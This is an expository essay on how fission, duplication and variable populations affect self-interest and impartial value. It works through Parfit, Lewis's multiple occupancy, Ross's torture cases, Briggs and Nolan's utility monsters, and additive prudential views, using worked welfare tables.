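# How duplicates and variable future populations affect what an agent should value

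## The cases and the concepts

People usually assume that someone alive now will be at most one person later, and that most choices don't change how many people there are. Philosophers of personal identity, population ethicists and decision theorists ask what an agent has reason to care about when one of these assumptions fails. A person might divide and leave two successors, have exact duplicates, or make a choice that determines how many people ever live. Many of the cases are imaginary, but the beliefs they reveal also guide everyday decisions about one's own future and decisions that affect later generations.

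In *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views*, Thornley describes a woman called Anna. Surgeons can split her brain in two and put each half into an exact replica of her body. The people who wake up, Lefty and Righty, share all of Anna's psychological features, and her stream of consciousness continues unbroken into both of theirs. Suppose the surgeons will operate next month whatever Anna does, and she has some money today. If she spends it, she gains 10 units of welfare in the weeks before the operation. If she saves it, Lefty and Righty will divide it and gain 6 units each. Should she save it?

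Anna might be asking what is in her own interest. Then she has to know whether 6 for Lefty and 6 for Righty count as a gain of 12, 6 or nothing for her. She might instead be asking which outcome is better impartially, as a stranger with no stake would judge it. In that case it is irrelevant that the money is hers and that Lefty and Righty will remember being her. She might also ask how much is at stake in her choice. Suppose a thousand exact duplicates of Anna, in identical clinics, face the same decision with the same information. Whatever reasoning leads her to save will lead all of them to save. Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, calls this kind of restriction on the joint decisions that agents could reach a "linking". Anna could take her linked decision to be worth a thousand times what it would be worth if she were alone, or she could hold that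 she doesn't affect the other savings accounts and needn't care about them.

### Being the same person and being exactly alike

The word "same" has two senses, and in these cases one can apply without the other. Two white billiard balls may be *qualitatively* identical, or exactly alike, but they are still two balls. If one is painted red, it is no longer qualitatively identical to its earlier self, but it is still *numerically* identical to it, meaning that it is the same ball. The example comes from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which set the terms for much of the later discussion. People who worry about their own future usually have numerical identity in mind. Parfit points out in *The Unimportance of Identity* that someone may expect to be a different person after marrying without thinking of marriage as death.

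Numerical identity holds only between a thing and itself, so Anna cannot be identical with two different people. If she were both Lefty and Righty, they would be the same person. That is hard to believe when we consider how their lives could diverge. Parfit imagines the two meeting years later, changed in appearance and with poor memories, and playing tennis without recognising each other.

### Four cases

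In *fission*, two or more later people are each related to one earlier person in the way that people ordinarily are to their past selves. Parfit builds up to the case in steps. A person would survive if surgeons moved her whole brain into the body of an identical sibling. People have survived strokes and injuries that disabled one hemisphere of the brain. So a person would presumably survive if half of her brain went into the sibling's body and the other half were destroyed. In fission, the other half also survives and goes into the body of another identical sibling. Parfit credits the case to the philosopher David Wiggins, whose version he had discussed in an earlier paper, *Personal Identity*. He doubts that the lower brain could ever be divided without damage, but regards this as a technical obstacle that does not weaken the case.

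Lefty and Righty are Anna's *successors*. A successor is a later person who continues an earlier one psychologically or physically, whether or not the two are the same person.

A *duplicate* is a being exactly like another but numerically distinct from it. Neither need descend from the other. In Parfit's story of the Teletransporter, a scanner on Earth records the state of every cell in a traveller's body, and a machine on Mars builds a Replica from new matter. In one version the scanner leaves the traveller alive, so he can talk to his Replica over an intercom. The two are exactly alike only at the start, because when the man on Earth pinches himself, the man on Mars feels nothing. To stay exactly alike, duplicates need matching brains and surroundings that match in everything either of them could notice. Armstrong describes a case close to this, in which a machine creates identical copies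 in separate, identical rooms. These copies are duplicates but not successors, because there is no earlier person for them to continue, whereas the Replica on Mars is arguably both.

Amnesia can produce copies of a person who has only one body. Suppose a woman goes to sleep on Sunday, wakes on Monday, and then takes a drug that erases her memory of the day, so that she wakes on Tuesday in exactly the same state as on Monday. On each day she remembers Sunday but not the other awakening, so her memory branches even though her body does not. Armstrong, who takes this case from the Sleeping Beauty problem in probability theory, treats the two awakenings as copies. He remarks that it is not obvious that the Monday copy would give up a chocolate so that the Tuesday copy could have three.

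An ordinary descendant is not a successor. Anna's granddaughter might look like her and share some of her opinions, but she would not remember Anna's life or carry out Anna's intentions, and no part of Anna's brain would go on working in her head. Human reproduction makes descendants easy to distinguish from successors, but we can imagine creatures for whom the distinction would disappear. Thornley describes people who reproduce a little like amoebae, dividing after 70 years, with one of the resulting pair living another 70 years before dividing in turn. A chain of fissions would link these people to their remote descendants, so any concern that Anna has for Lefty and Righty as her successors might, for them, extend over thousands of years.

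### Continuity

Lefty has *continuity*, which the granddaughter lacks. Continuity means the links of memory, character, intention and physical realisation that join a person to later stages. Parfit builds the psychological part from direct connections, which hold when someone remembers an experience she had, carries out an intention she formed, or keeps a belief or a desire. Psychological connectedness consists of such connections, whether one or several thousand. Parfit calls it strong when the number of connections over any day is at least half the number that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly all actual people. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

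A woman of sixty may have few direct connections with herself at forty, but she is still continuous with that earlier self, because on each day in between she was strongly connected with herself the day before. Parfit (1973) compared continuity with being related to someone, which all relatives are equally, and connectedness with being closely related, which is a matter of degree. If an agent's self-concern tracks connectedness rather than continuity, she has less reason to care about a successor who will have changed a great deal by the time the benefit arrives.

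Accounts of psychological continuity also differ over what must cause it. Memory normally depends on the survival of the brain, and on a narrow account only this normal cause counts. On wider accounts any reliable cause is enough, or any cause at all, so the Replica on Mars is psychologically continuous with the traveller. *Reasons and Persons* uses "relation R" for psychological connectedness, continuity or both, with the right kind of cause, and Parfit accepts any cause. He takes physical continuity to require that enough of the same brain continue to exist as the brain of a living person. Lefty and Righty are each psychologically and physically continuous with Anna, since each has a working half of her brain.

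If only one of them had woken up, most philosophers who explain identity by continuity would say that Anna had survived as that person. They usually also require that nobody else be continuous with her in the same way, and fission violates this requirement. Parfit concludes that identity is not what matters in survival, though others disagree.

### Welfare and non-existence

To compare outcomes in these cases, philosophers put numbers on how well lives go. Thornley assigns a number to each *life-episode*, a period within a person's life, on a scale with a meaningful zero. A positive number marks an episode that is good for the person to live and a negative number one that is bad for her. Zero marks an episode that is neither. He assumes that the scale applies across persons, so that one can ask whether Lefty is better off than Righty, and that ratios are meaningful, so that one can say that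 100 is twice 50. His first fission table, with the outcomes as columns, gives Anna a choice about the operation itself:

| | No Split | Split A |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80 | 70 |
| Lefty | Ω | 100 |
| Righty | Ω | 100 |

Without the operation, Anna lives a life worth 80 and dies. With it, she lives an episode worth 70 before fission, and Lefty and Righty then each live a *life-branch* worth 100. A life-branch begins immediately after fission and ends at death or at the next fission.

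The symbol Ω means that the person does not exist in that outcome. It differs from zero, which means that the person exists and has a life that is neutral for her. Philosophers disagree about whether existence and nonexistence can be compared at all, for instance by saying that existing at 100 is better for Lefty than never existing. Parfit thought that one could defensibly say either that causing a person to exist can benefit that person or that it cannot.

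### Choices that change who exists

Parfit sorts choices by asking whether exactly the same people would ever live in both outcomes and, if not, whether the same number would. In a *same-people choice*, the population is fixed and only its welfare varies. Suppose someone leaves broken glass in a wood and a child steps on it a century later. If the same child would otherwise have walked through the wood unharmed, this was a same-people choice, and it straightforwardly harmed the child.

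A *same-number choice* changes which people exist but not how many. Parfit argues that if a child had been conceived more than a month earlier or later, someone else would have been born, so a woman who waits some years before having her only child has a different child. Large policies also change who is born, because they alter who meets whom and when couples conceive. He supposes that after three centuries, a community might contain nobody who would have been born under a different policy. This creates the non-identity problem, in which a choice lowers the quality of later lives without being worse for anyone who lives them. A *different-number choice*, such as whether to have a child at all, changes both how many people exist and who they are. Very many everyday choices affect identity or number, but nobody can predict the particular effects, so Parfit thinks one can usually treat those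 choices as if the population were fixed.

Anna's decision about her money is a same-people choice, because the surgeons will operate whether she saves or not. Her choice between No Split and Split A is harder to classify, because the number of people the operation adds depends on one's view of personal identity. It adds two people if Lefty and Righty are both new, and one if Anna survives as one of them.

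### Preferences about me and preferences about everyone

Two agents can be exactly alike and still want different things. Armstrong gives the example of two nationalists from different countries who both believe in "my country right or wrong". They use the same words, but "my country" refers to a different country for each. A *self-regarding* preference similarly refers to the agent herself, as in "better for me". If two selfish duplicates of Anna each want the same chocolate, they disagree about which outcome is preferable, even though their psychology is identical. An *impartial* preference gives no special place to the agent or to anyone else, so duplicates who share one will rank every outcome alike.

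Armstrong also describes a *copy-altruist*, whose attitude falls between these two. She does not mind whether she or one of her copies gets the chocolate, but she would rather have it herself than let Cinderella have it. He finds selfishness harder to define than altruism, because even a selfish agent has to value some sufficiently close future version of herself to make decisions at all, and it is unclear which versions are close enough.

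An impartial agent still needs a way to rank populations. On the *total view*, the better population has the larger sum of welfare, while on the *average view* it has the higher mean welfare.

With fission, both calculations depend on who the people are. If Anna, Lefty and Righty are three people, Split A has a total of 270 and an average of 90. But in *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, Briggs and Nolan examine the theory of *multiple occupancy*, on which two people share Anna's body before the operation and have separate bodies afterward. If a life's welfare is the sum of the welfare of its parts, each of these two people has a life worth 170. The total is then 340, because Anna's 70 is counted twice, and the average is 170. Either way, Split A is better than No Split, which has 80. If the figures were instead 30 for Anna and 20 for each successor, the total would be 70 on the first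 count and 100 on the second, so the total view would favor the operation only on the second count. Briggs and Nolan suggest that a defender of such sums could avoid the double-counting by adding up the welfare of stages of people instead of whole people.

### Five positions and three disputes

The main positions disagree about whether Anna should save. If her concern follows identity, she should spend, because saving gives her only 6 in return for her 10 if one of the two will be her, and nothing if neither will. On the additive view of self-interest, she should save, because the benefits to her successors add up to 12. If a fixed total of self-concern is instead divided equally among successors, each benefit counts at half its size, the total is 6, and she should spend. If every life counts alike, 12 outweighs 10 no matter whose lives they are. The remaining position is that only some people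 count in the ordinary way, while others are "extra" because, for example, they are merely future or merely possible. If all merely future people are extra, and Lefty and Righty are among them, the case for saving is weak. If the extra people are those whose existence depends on the choice, Lefty and Righty count in full, since Anna's decision about the money does not affect whether they will exist.

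These positions conflict on three questions. The first is whether an exact duplicate, with the same experiences as the original, adds any value to the world. The second is whether the thousand Annas in their separate clinics raise the stakes of each one's decision. The third is whether a person's self-interest would become impartial concern if she had a great many successors and cared about each as she cares about herself.

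## Self-interest that follows personal identity

Most people believe that they have a special reason to care about a future person only if that person will be them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* presents this belief alongside two others: that we are responsible only for what we ourselves did, and that imposing a loss on one person to benefit another is worse than trading a loss for a gain within one life. Someone who stops basing self-concern on identity may have to revise the other two beliefs as well.

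The case for the common view starts from prudence. If Anna skips a holiday to pay for a better one next year, she loses nothing overall, because she is the one who gets the better holiday. If her sister takes it instead, Anna has been generous, however closely her sister resembles her. Fear also depends on whose pain it will be. Anna can be very sorry that a stranger faces a painful operation, but she doesn't brace herself for the pain. Roache (2010), in *Fission, cohabitation, and the concern for future survival*, adds that our desire to have a future at all is more basic than our desire for a good one.

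Law and morality also rely on identity. Noonan (2023), in *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics*, calls it a platitude that only the person who did something deserves punishment or reward for it. He imagines a society where people can choose fission and often do, and where nobody has a basic desire for their own continued existence and well-being. If fission ended the original person, a rule of punishing only the wrongdoer would have no purpose there, because wrongdoers could escape punishment by dividing and wouldn't mind ceasing to exist.

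Parfit rejects the common view but still feels drawn to it. In his *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, someone about to divide protests that if nobody alive afterwards will be him, this can't be as good as surviving. Parfit was replying to David Lewis's 1976 paper *Survival and Identity*. Lewis thought that if philosophy and common sense disagreed about what matters in survival, we would have to side with common sense. But common sense doesn't settle who survives fission, and an agent whose concern follows identity has to know who survives before she can act on that concern.

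### The non-branching account

Philosophers usually approach this question through a story by Sydney Shoemaker. Surgeons move Brown's brain into Robinson's skull, and the person who wakes up, Brownson, has Brown's memories and character. According to Noonan, most modern philosophers find it undeniable that Brownson is Brown, which suggests that personal identity consists in psychological continuity with a suitable cause. Fission is a problem for this theory, because Lefty and Righty have equally good claims to be Anna and can't both be her.

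Shoemaker and others therefore hold that continuity is enough for identity only if no one else is equally continuous with the original person. On this *non-branching account*, Anna ceases to exist when the surgeons divide her brain, and Lefty and Righty are both new people.

Some philosophers deny that Anna must be neither Lefty nor Righty just because she is not both. *Must Objects Which Undergo Fission Cease to Exist?* argues that the original could be just one of the two, even though it would be arbitrary which. The 2001 dissertation *The Further Fact View of Personal Identity* defends the view that identity is a fact beyond continuity, and that it could matter even when nobody, including the people involved, could tell who was the original. If that is right, Anna may wake up as Lefty or as Righty without anyone knowing which, but she should spend her money in either case.

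The non-branching account makes survival depend on something that looks irrelevant. If a nurse drops the right half of Anna's brain before the surgeons can use it, Anna wakes up as Lefty. If the surgeons do use it, Anna does not survive, although Lefty's head and body are the same either way. Bernard Williams argued from the contrary principle that whether a later person is identical with an earlier one can depend only on those two and the relations between them. *Part-Intrinsicality* (J. Robert G. Williams, 2011) describes the thought behind this principle, which is that whether you survive an event seems to depend on what goes on with you, and your surroundings shouldn't make a difference.

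If Anna's self-interest follows identity, this oddity gives her a reason to bribe the nurse to drop half of her brain. She would refuse the operation in the table above, since 70 for her is worse than 80, and the 100 that each successor enjoys would not count as part of her good. If whoever wakes up will suffer terrible pain, she would instead have a selfish reason to insist on both transplants, because she could escape the pain by ceasing to exist. Parfit's followers conclude that we don't have the basic desire for our own existence that we think we have. Someone who wants to keep the desire can instead deny that fission ends anyone's existence.

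### Multiple occupancy

Lewis denied it. In his theory, people are made up of *person-stages*, much as roads are made up of stretches of road. Lewis (1983) explains in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"* that a stage is a physical object that walks, talks and has beliefs, but lasts only briefly. His 1976 paper, as quoted in Gilmore's *Homunculi are people too!*, defines a person as "a maximal R-interrelated aggregate of person-stages".

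An aggregate of stages is "R-interrelated" if every stage in it bears relation R (Parfit's psychological continuity and connectedness) to every other. It is "maximal" if no larger R-interrelated aggregate contains it. Without the maximality condition, all of Anna's stages on a single Tuesday would together count as a person.

The definition implies that a fission case involves two people. Anna's stages before the operation bear R to both Lefty's later stages and Righty's. But Lefty's later stages don't bear R to Righty's, so the stages are not all R-interrelated. There are two maximal aggregates, one consisting of the early stages plus Lefty's later ones and the other of the early stages plus Righty's. Both people existed from the beginning and shared a body until the surgeons separated them. Denis Robinson, who named this view multiple occupancy, argued that one can accept it without believing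 in temporal parts, but stages make it easier to describe.

It sounds wrong to say that two people are sitting in Anna's chair. According to *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, Lewis answers that we count people at a time *t* by *identity-at-t* rather than by identity. Two people are identical-at-*t* when they have exactly the same stage at *t*. Similarly, someone who crosses a street where two bus routes run together crosses only one street. Counted this way, there is one person before the operation and two afterwards, which is how most people would describe the case.

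On this theory, people survive fission, so they needn't fear it as death and can't use it as an escape. Whether Anna's body has a surviving occupant doesn't depend on the nurse's carelessness. Lewis also thought he had reconciled Parfit with common sense, because two stages bear relation R to each other exactly when some single person has both.

Parfit objected that the person who has both the present and future stages may be the wrong one. Suppose Lefty dies soon after the operation and Righty lives for decades. Before the operation, Lefty's current stage bears R to stages of Righty's old age, but the person who has all of those stages is Righty. If R is what matters in survival, the relation that matters connects Lefty to a future that isn't his. Parfit also compared the theory to saying that East and West Germany were different nations even before 1945. The theory counts what looks like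 one ordinary person as two because of what will happen later.

Lewis replied that Lefty can't have wanted quite what Parfit supposes. Before the operation, one shared stage does the thinking for both Lefty and Righty, so it can't want one thing for Lefty and another for Righty. The closest they can come to the ordinary wish to survive is a plural wish, which could be weak ("let at least one of us survive") or strong ("let all of us survive"). Righty's long life satisfies the weak wish, and since the two share that wish, Lefty gets what he wanted. Lewis argued that the weak wish is the important one, because if it were the strong one, Righty wouldn't have got what he wanted either, although he obviously survives.

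Lewis uses a kind of insurance, taken from a book by Justin Leiber, to show that ordinary people might have the weak wish. A company regularly records your mind, and if you die in an accident it plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. Lewis thinks anyone who would find this fairly satisfactory mainly has the weak wish.

Perhaps many people would buy the policy. But the common view was that I care about a future person because that person will be me. On Lewis's account, someone else's survival satisfies Lefty's wish for his own survival. He admits that his plural wishes are not perfectly commonsensical, but that seems to me too mild a concession.

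### Ross's torture cases

In *Divided we fall*, Ross (2014) argues that neither account of fission saves self-interest that follows identity. He also thinks Parfit's alternative has unwelcome results. Noonan, who sets out the argument to answer it, describes a man, Clive, who has known nothing but torture. Clive must choose between two operations. In one, surgeons keep half of his brain and replace the other half with a copy, so that one person wakes up. In the other, he undergoes fission. More torture follows either operation.

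| Option | Who wakes up | Torture after the operation |
|---|---|---|
| Single Torture | One person, with Clive's left hemisphere | 10 years |
| Double Torture | Lefty and Righty | 10 years for Lefty, 9 for Righty |
| Stochastic Single Torture | One person, with the left or right hemisphere, depending on a coin toss | 10 years |
| Stochastic Double Torture | Lefty and Righty | 10 years for one and 9 for the other, depending on a coin toss |

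On the non-branching account, Clive survives Single Torture and suffers for ten more years. In Double Torture, he ceases to exist and suffers no more, while two new people suffer for a combined nineteen years. If his self-interest follows identity, it favours Double Torture, yet it is very hard to believe that he has any important reason to prefer it.

Multiple occupancy handles this choice better. Single Torture contains one person whose life is nothing but pain. Double Torture contains someone who suffers just as long, plus another person whose life is also not worth living, so choosing it spares nobody any suffering.

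The coin toss is meant to remove this advantage. In Stochastic Double Torture, Lefty and Righty each have an even chance of nine or ten years of torture, so each can expect 9.5. The single person in Stochastic Single Torture is certain to suffer for ten. So whichever occupant Clive is, he can expect six months less torture if he chooses fission. Ross needs to claim only that self-interest gives Clive an important kind of reason to choose fission, not that Clive should choose it all things considered, since Clive might refuse for the sake of the additional victim. Even the weaker claim is hard to accept when fission raises the total from ten years of torture to nineteen.

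### Can Clive think "I"?

Noonan replies that the figure of 9.5 years rests on a mistake. If the surgeons are going to perform fission, there are already two people beforehand, rather than a single Clive. Neither can pick himself out with the word "I", because any thought that one has, the other has too. They can only think "we", meaning either "all of us" or "some of us", as Lewis said. Both know that one will suffer for ten years and the other for nine. But neither can wonder "Will I be the one who gets ten?", so neither can expect 9.5 years for himself.

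If the surgeons are not going to perform fission, there is one person, and he can refer to himself. But he cannot know this before the choice. Noonan compares him to someone who talks about "the surviving sons of Katie Elder" without knowing whether she has one surviving son or several.

Ross also argues from who would have existed if Clive had chosen differently. It seems that Lefty would have existed if the surgeons had kept only the left hemisphere. It also seems that whoever chooses to keep only the left hemisphere would still have existed if they had chosen to keep only the right. So Lefty would apparently have existed in that case too. Ross thinks that a defender of multiple occupancy must deny this. He compares a fission in which Lefty suffers for nine years and Righty for ten with an operation that keeps only the right hemisphere and leaves one person to suffer for ten. The fission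 just adds nine years of torture, and Ross holds that Lefty can't have a selfish reason to prefer it.

Noonan thinks that Lefty, one of the two people produced by the fission, has a good selfish reason to be glad of it, even though an impartial observer could reasonably see nothing in its favour. After the fission, Lefty can think "I" again, and he can truly say that he would have suffered for ten years if the surgeons had kept only the right hemisphere. Noonan bases this on *counterpart theory*, on which what would have happened to someone depends on what happens to the people who represent him in other possible situations. In the situation without fission, the single patient represents both Lefty and Righty, so that patient's suffering is what would have happened to Lefty.

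This answer is a problem for Noonan's reply about the coin. After Stochastic Double Torture, whoever gets nine years can say that he would otherwise have had ten, and whoever gets ten can say that he would have had ten anyway. The occupants can work out before they choose that one of them will be glad of the fission and that neither will have a selfish reason to regret it. Noonan can insist that a reason someone acquires only after the operation is not a reason beforehand, but people ordinarily take into account what they can foresee having reason to be glad of.

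The expected 9.5 years also don't seem to depend on what anyone can think. The coin might land either way, so the person who will wake up with the left hemisphere has an even chance of nine years whether or not he can single himself out. A newborn can't think "I" either, and a vaccination can still be in her interest. The occupants could even say in the plural, "However many of us there are, each of us faces ten years if we choose the single operation and an expected 9.5 if we choose fission."

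Noonan could answer that this plural thought compares different groups of people, because fission adds an extra victim. The extra victim is a good reason to refuse, but that reason concerns the victim's interests. He might do better to allow "each of us" reasoning only when the same occupants exist whatever they choose. Anna's decision about her money meets this condition, since the surgeons will operate anyway. Spending gives each occupant 10 and saving only 6, so the occupants have a selfish reason to spend. Clive's decision doesn't meet the condition. The drawback is that patients couldn't use self-interest to decide whether to undergo fission at all, which is probably what most of them would ask about first.

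### Counting the occupants

Multiple occupancy also affects what other people should do, if they care about everyone's welfare and there are more people around than they can see. Briggs and Nolan combine it with the assumptions that we should bring about the greatest total or average well-being, and that we find this total or average by working out each person's welfare and then aggregating. They call the second assumption Count the Happy People.

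In Anna's case, an impartial stranger who thought of her as one person before the operation would want her to save, because saving produces 12 and spending only 10. But if two people share her body, both enjoy what she buys. Spending then produces 20 and saving still produces 12, so the stranger should want her to spend.

In Briggs and Nolan's own example, what seem to be six people are about to divide a cherry pie equally. The first sixth gives its eater 32 units of welfare, and each further slice gives half as much as the one before, so a whole pie is worth 63. Then one of the six announces that doctors will divide her into a hundred people next week. A hundred people are therefore already sitting in her chair, and she asks for the whole pie.

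| | Equal shares | Whole pie to the future hundred |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the other five | 32 | 0 |
| Each of the future hundred | 32 | 63 |
| Total | 3,360 | 6,300 |
| Average over 105 people | 32 | 60 |

The five lose 160 between them and the hundred gain 3,100. (Briggs and Nolan print averages of 29.52 and 16, which don't fit their own figures, but the result of the comparison is the same.) The hundred don't need to remember the pie or benefit from it after the operation. The example doesn't depend on so large a number either. If she were going to divide into only three people, a second slice would be worth 48 to them, more than the 32 it would give anyone else at the table.

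Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism by imagining a *utility monster*, who gets so much more out of resources than other people do that utilitarianism requires giving it everything. The woman with the fission appointment enjoys pie no more than her friends do, but she wins because the sum includes her enjoyment a hundred times.

Lewis's definition can imply that one body contains many people even without fission. He imagined a man called Methuselah, who lives for 969 years and changes psychologically at the normal rate, so that after 137 years nothing is left of his earlier memories, ambitions and character. Suppose that two stages bear R to each other only if they lie within 137 years of each other. Then every 137-year stretch of Methuselah's life is a maximal R-interrelated aggregate, and so a person. At his 300th birthday party, his body contains one person who lives from year 200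 to year 337, another who lives from year 250 to year 387, and infinitely many others if time is infinitely divisible.

The total view can't count a free birthday cake for Methuselah as an improvement. If all of the lives in his body are worth living, their total value is already infinite, and the cake doesn't increase it. We could call the cake an improvement because it benefits some people and harms nobody, but that principle no longer applies if the cake also causes indigestion the next morning. Some of the people in Methuselah's body will have come to an end by then and get only the cake, while others begin too late for the cake and get only the indigestion.

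The average view has worse implications. Two ordinary guests, Bill and Ted, make up a vanishing fraction of an infinite population, so their welfare has no effect on the average. The view would therefore justify years of misery for Bill and Ted in the mine to get Methuselah a diamond that gave him a little pleasure.

A defender of multiple occupancy can avoid counting many people in Methuselah's body by letting R hold across overlapping chains of connections, as continuity does. Methuselah would then be one person for all 969 years. But Briggs and Nolan point out that infinite fission would bring the problem back. Suppose doctors divide someone after one minute, divide both successors half a minute later, divide all four a quarter of a minute after that, and so on. After two minutes there would be infinitely many successors, all of whom had shared the original body. This case is much more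 fanciful than a single split brain, and a defender might fairly give it less weight than the pie.

In their last case, fission makes every life worse but still raises the total. A patient has a week to live. Her hospital has a machine that divides people without lengthening their lives and leaves every successor in chronic pain. Suppose her life so far has been worth 100, an ordinary last week would add nothing, and the pain would subtract 40 from the value of each successor's life. Without the machine, there is one life worth 100. Dividing her produces two lives worth 60 each, because each includes the whole of her happy past, so the total rises to 120. On the total view, the doctor should go ahead, and should repeat the procedure as long as each pass leaves each successor with a life worth more than half of what it would otherwise have been.

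The average view forbids it, since 60 is less than 100. But this may be a worse result for the total view than Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, in which a vast population with lives barely worth living counts as better than a small and very happy one. The additional people in Parfit's case arguably gain by existing, whereas here, if the undivided patient represents each successor in the way Noonan describes, every successor would have been better off without the machine.

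### Measuring stages instead of people

Some consequentialists may accept all this. Briggs and Nolan imagine one arguing that the public once found it just as strange to count every person equally, or that our intuitions about bizarre cases are unreliable. The second argument works only if people rarely share bodies, and on some versions of the theory they might do so often. David Braddon-Mitchell and Caroline West hold that what counts as survival depends partly on people's own practices. They conclude that if someone who regards teletransportation as death comes to regard it as travel just before stepping into the machine, two overlapping people were there, one who dies on departure and one who arrives.

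Lewis's way of counting won't solve the problem. Counting by identity-at-*t* gives the number of people, and so the amount of welfare, at one moment. A consequentialist wants to make the world better across all the times she can affect, so she needs a measure that isn't tied to any one time.

Briggs and Nolan's preferred remedy for consequentialists is to add up the welfare of person-stages, which reverses the verdicts. Equal shares of the pie produce 192, while the single glutton produces only 63. Saving Anna's money is again worth 12, compared with 10 for the alternative. The patient's happy past contributes 100 only once and the two painful weeks subtract 80, so the doctor should leave the machine switched off.

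The remedy conflicts with the view that the shape of a life matters. J. David Velleman compares a life that begins in poverty and rises steadily to a contented old age with one that begins idyllically and declines into misery. Their stages could be equally good, one for one, in reverse order, and a sum over stages would then give both lives the same value. Velleman holds that the person whose life improves is better off, and Michael Slote has argued along similar lines.

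One reply is that we don't really imagine the stages as equally good, or that our liking for happy endings isn't evidence about welfare. The other is to let a stage's welfare depend on other stages that bear R to it. Briggs and Nolan sketch a theory on which each stage has its own *proto-wellbeing*, and its full well-being also includes the proto-wellbeing of the stages that continue it, perhaps at a discount. For someone about to divide, those include the stages of every successor, so the theory would still need a rule for whether two good futures count for more than one.

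## Self-interest that adds up over successors

Parfit's argument about fission gives part of such a rule. If it is sound, Anna has reason to care about Lefty and Righty even though she will be neither of them, and dividing is better for her than dying. The argument leaves open whether dividing is also better for her than waking up as one person.

### Parfit's double success

In *Do Lefty and Righty Matter More Than Lefty Alone?*, Gustafsson and Kosonen (2022) set out the argument by comparing possible results of the operation. In Double Failure, both transplants fail. In Single Success, Lefty wakes up and lives for 40 years, but the transplant to Righty fails. In Double Success, Lefty and Righty both wake up, and each lives for 40 years. Every year of these lives is equally good.

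Suppose Anna is the patient. In Single Success, half a brain is presumably enough for her to survive, which is better for her than dying in Double Failure. Lefty is her only successor in Single Success, so her relation to Lefty must contain whatever matters in survival.

Now suppose that Righty's transplant succeeds too. Parfit asked, "How could a double success be a failure?" Lefty still has the same half of Anna's brain and the same memories. If the relation that matters is *intrinsic*, meaning that it depends only on the two people it connects, then Anna's relation to Lefty still contains what matters, and the same reasoning applies to Righty.

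On the non-branching account, Anna is neither of her two successors. But she still has what matters in survival, so Parfit concludes that this is continuity rather than identity.

Lewis would deny that Anna's life ends with the operation. Gustafsson (2018), in *The Unimportance of Being Any Future Person*, raises a different objection, that Parfit's reasoning fails against the view Parfit meant to attack. On that view, surviving until some future time matters because someone alive then will be you. Gustafsson offers a revised argument that he thinks does refute it.

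The claim that Righty's arrival spoils Anna's relation to Lefty is harder to defend. In *Does Division Multiply Desert?*, Pummer (2014) imagines a pill that would liquefy the right hemisphere as soon as it separated from the left, so that only Lefty woke up. He thinks someone about to divide would have no prudential reason to take it. If he is right, two good successors are at least as good for Anna as one.

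### Adding the benefits

The simplest way to count a second successor is to add. Thornley quotes a version of this idea from Nils Holtug's *Persons, Interests, and Justice* (2010), where Holtug calls it the Additive Prudential View. Anna's self-interest is the sum of the benefits to all of her successors, each discounted by the strength of her link to that successor:

*S* = *w*₁*b*₁ + *w*₂*b*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*b*ₙ

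Here *b*₁ is the benefit to one successor and *w*₁ is the strength of the link to that successor, on a scale from 0 (no link) to 1 (a link as strong as Anna's to herself tomorrow). If both links are at full strength, Anna should save her money, as before. If both have a strength of 0.8, *S* falls from 12 to 9.6 and she should spend it.

Holtug's link is the continuous physical realisation of a person's psychology, so a Replica built on Mars from new matter apparently doesn't count. Gustafsson and Kosonen, in *Prudential Longtermism*, use a psychological link instead and add up the welfare of very short stages of people. They measure a direct link by how much of the earlier stage's psychology the later stage shares or remembers, and they multiply the strengths of the links in a chain. If Lefty keeps 90 per cent of his psychology from each year to the next, Anna's link to him after ten years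 is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 0.35. Where several chains lead to the same later stage, they use the strongest.

### Giving up a better undivided life

If benefits add up, Anna should sometimes give up a good undivided life for two successors who do worse. Thornley's example, which he uses against views on which only some people count, gives her these options:

| | No Split | Split B | Split C |
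|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80 | 10 | 10 |
| Lefty | Ω | 90 | 60 |
| Righty | Ω | 10 | 60 |
| Sum | 80 | 110 | 130 |

The sum is higher in Split C. But Anna's life along either branch of Split C totals only 10 + 60 = 70, less than the 80 she would have without the operation. Thornley still argues that Split C is better for her, without assuming that benefits add up.

He begins with Split B. If only Lefty woke up, Anna would have 10 before the operation and a continuation worth 90 after it, which is better than the 80 in No Split. Righty's life is also worth living, and it is hard to see how adding him could make things worse for her. So Split B is better for Anna than No Split. Compared with Split B, Split C gives Lefty 30 less and Righty 50 more. The benefits are more equal, and their total and average are higher, so Split C seems better for her than Split B. Therefore, Split C is also better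 for her than No Split.

Gustafsson and Kosonen use the same structure for *uploading*, which means scanning someone's brain and simulating it on a computer. If one simulation enjoys four good years, adding a second that enjoys one good year seems no worse for the person scanned. Giving each simulation three good years instead seems better for her, because the two years one gains outweigh the year the other loses. So two three-year simulations are better for her than a single four-year one.

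Their 2022 argument is more cautious because it doesn't require anyone to lose anything. Suppose a mishap would leave Righty with only 20 years. Having Lefty for 40 years and Righty for 20 is at least as good for Anna as having Lefty alone. It would be better for her if Righty also lived for 40 years and Lefty's life stayed the same. So Double Success is better for her than Single Success.

### What a critic can reject

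Thornley's argument depends on three assumptions: the relation that matters is intrinsic, the larger and more equal benefits in Split C are better for Anna than those in Split B, and "better for" is transitive, so that if C is better than B and B is better than No Split, C is better than No Split.

Transitivity is the hardest of these to give up. If Anna preferred C to B, B to No Split, and No Split to C, she might pay a little for each exchange and end up with her original option and less money. Gustafsson and Kosonen cite a "money-pump" argument of this kind and the view that transitivity is part of the logic of "better".

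Accepting Parfit's conclusion doesn't commit someone to the view that the relation is intrinsic. Parfit needs to claim only that Righty's arrival doesn't destroy what matters in Anna's relation to Lefty. The arguments for more successors also require that this relation remain just as valuable to her. A critic could say that Lefty still matters to Anna, but only half as much once Righty exists, because a fixed total of concern is divided between them. Thornley finds this implausible. He thinks Anna can decide whether a sacrifice for Lefty is worth it without first finding out whether Righty will exist.

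The assumption about equalising gains is easier to reject. A critic might compare a second successor to a spare key, which doesn't make the first key any less useful but isn't needed. On this view, Anna's self-interest depends only on her best-off successor, so No Split is worth 80 to her, Split B 100 and Split C 70. She can accept that adding Righty does no harm and still refuse to give up any of Lefty's welfare for him.

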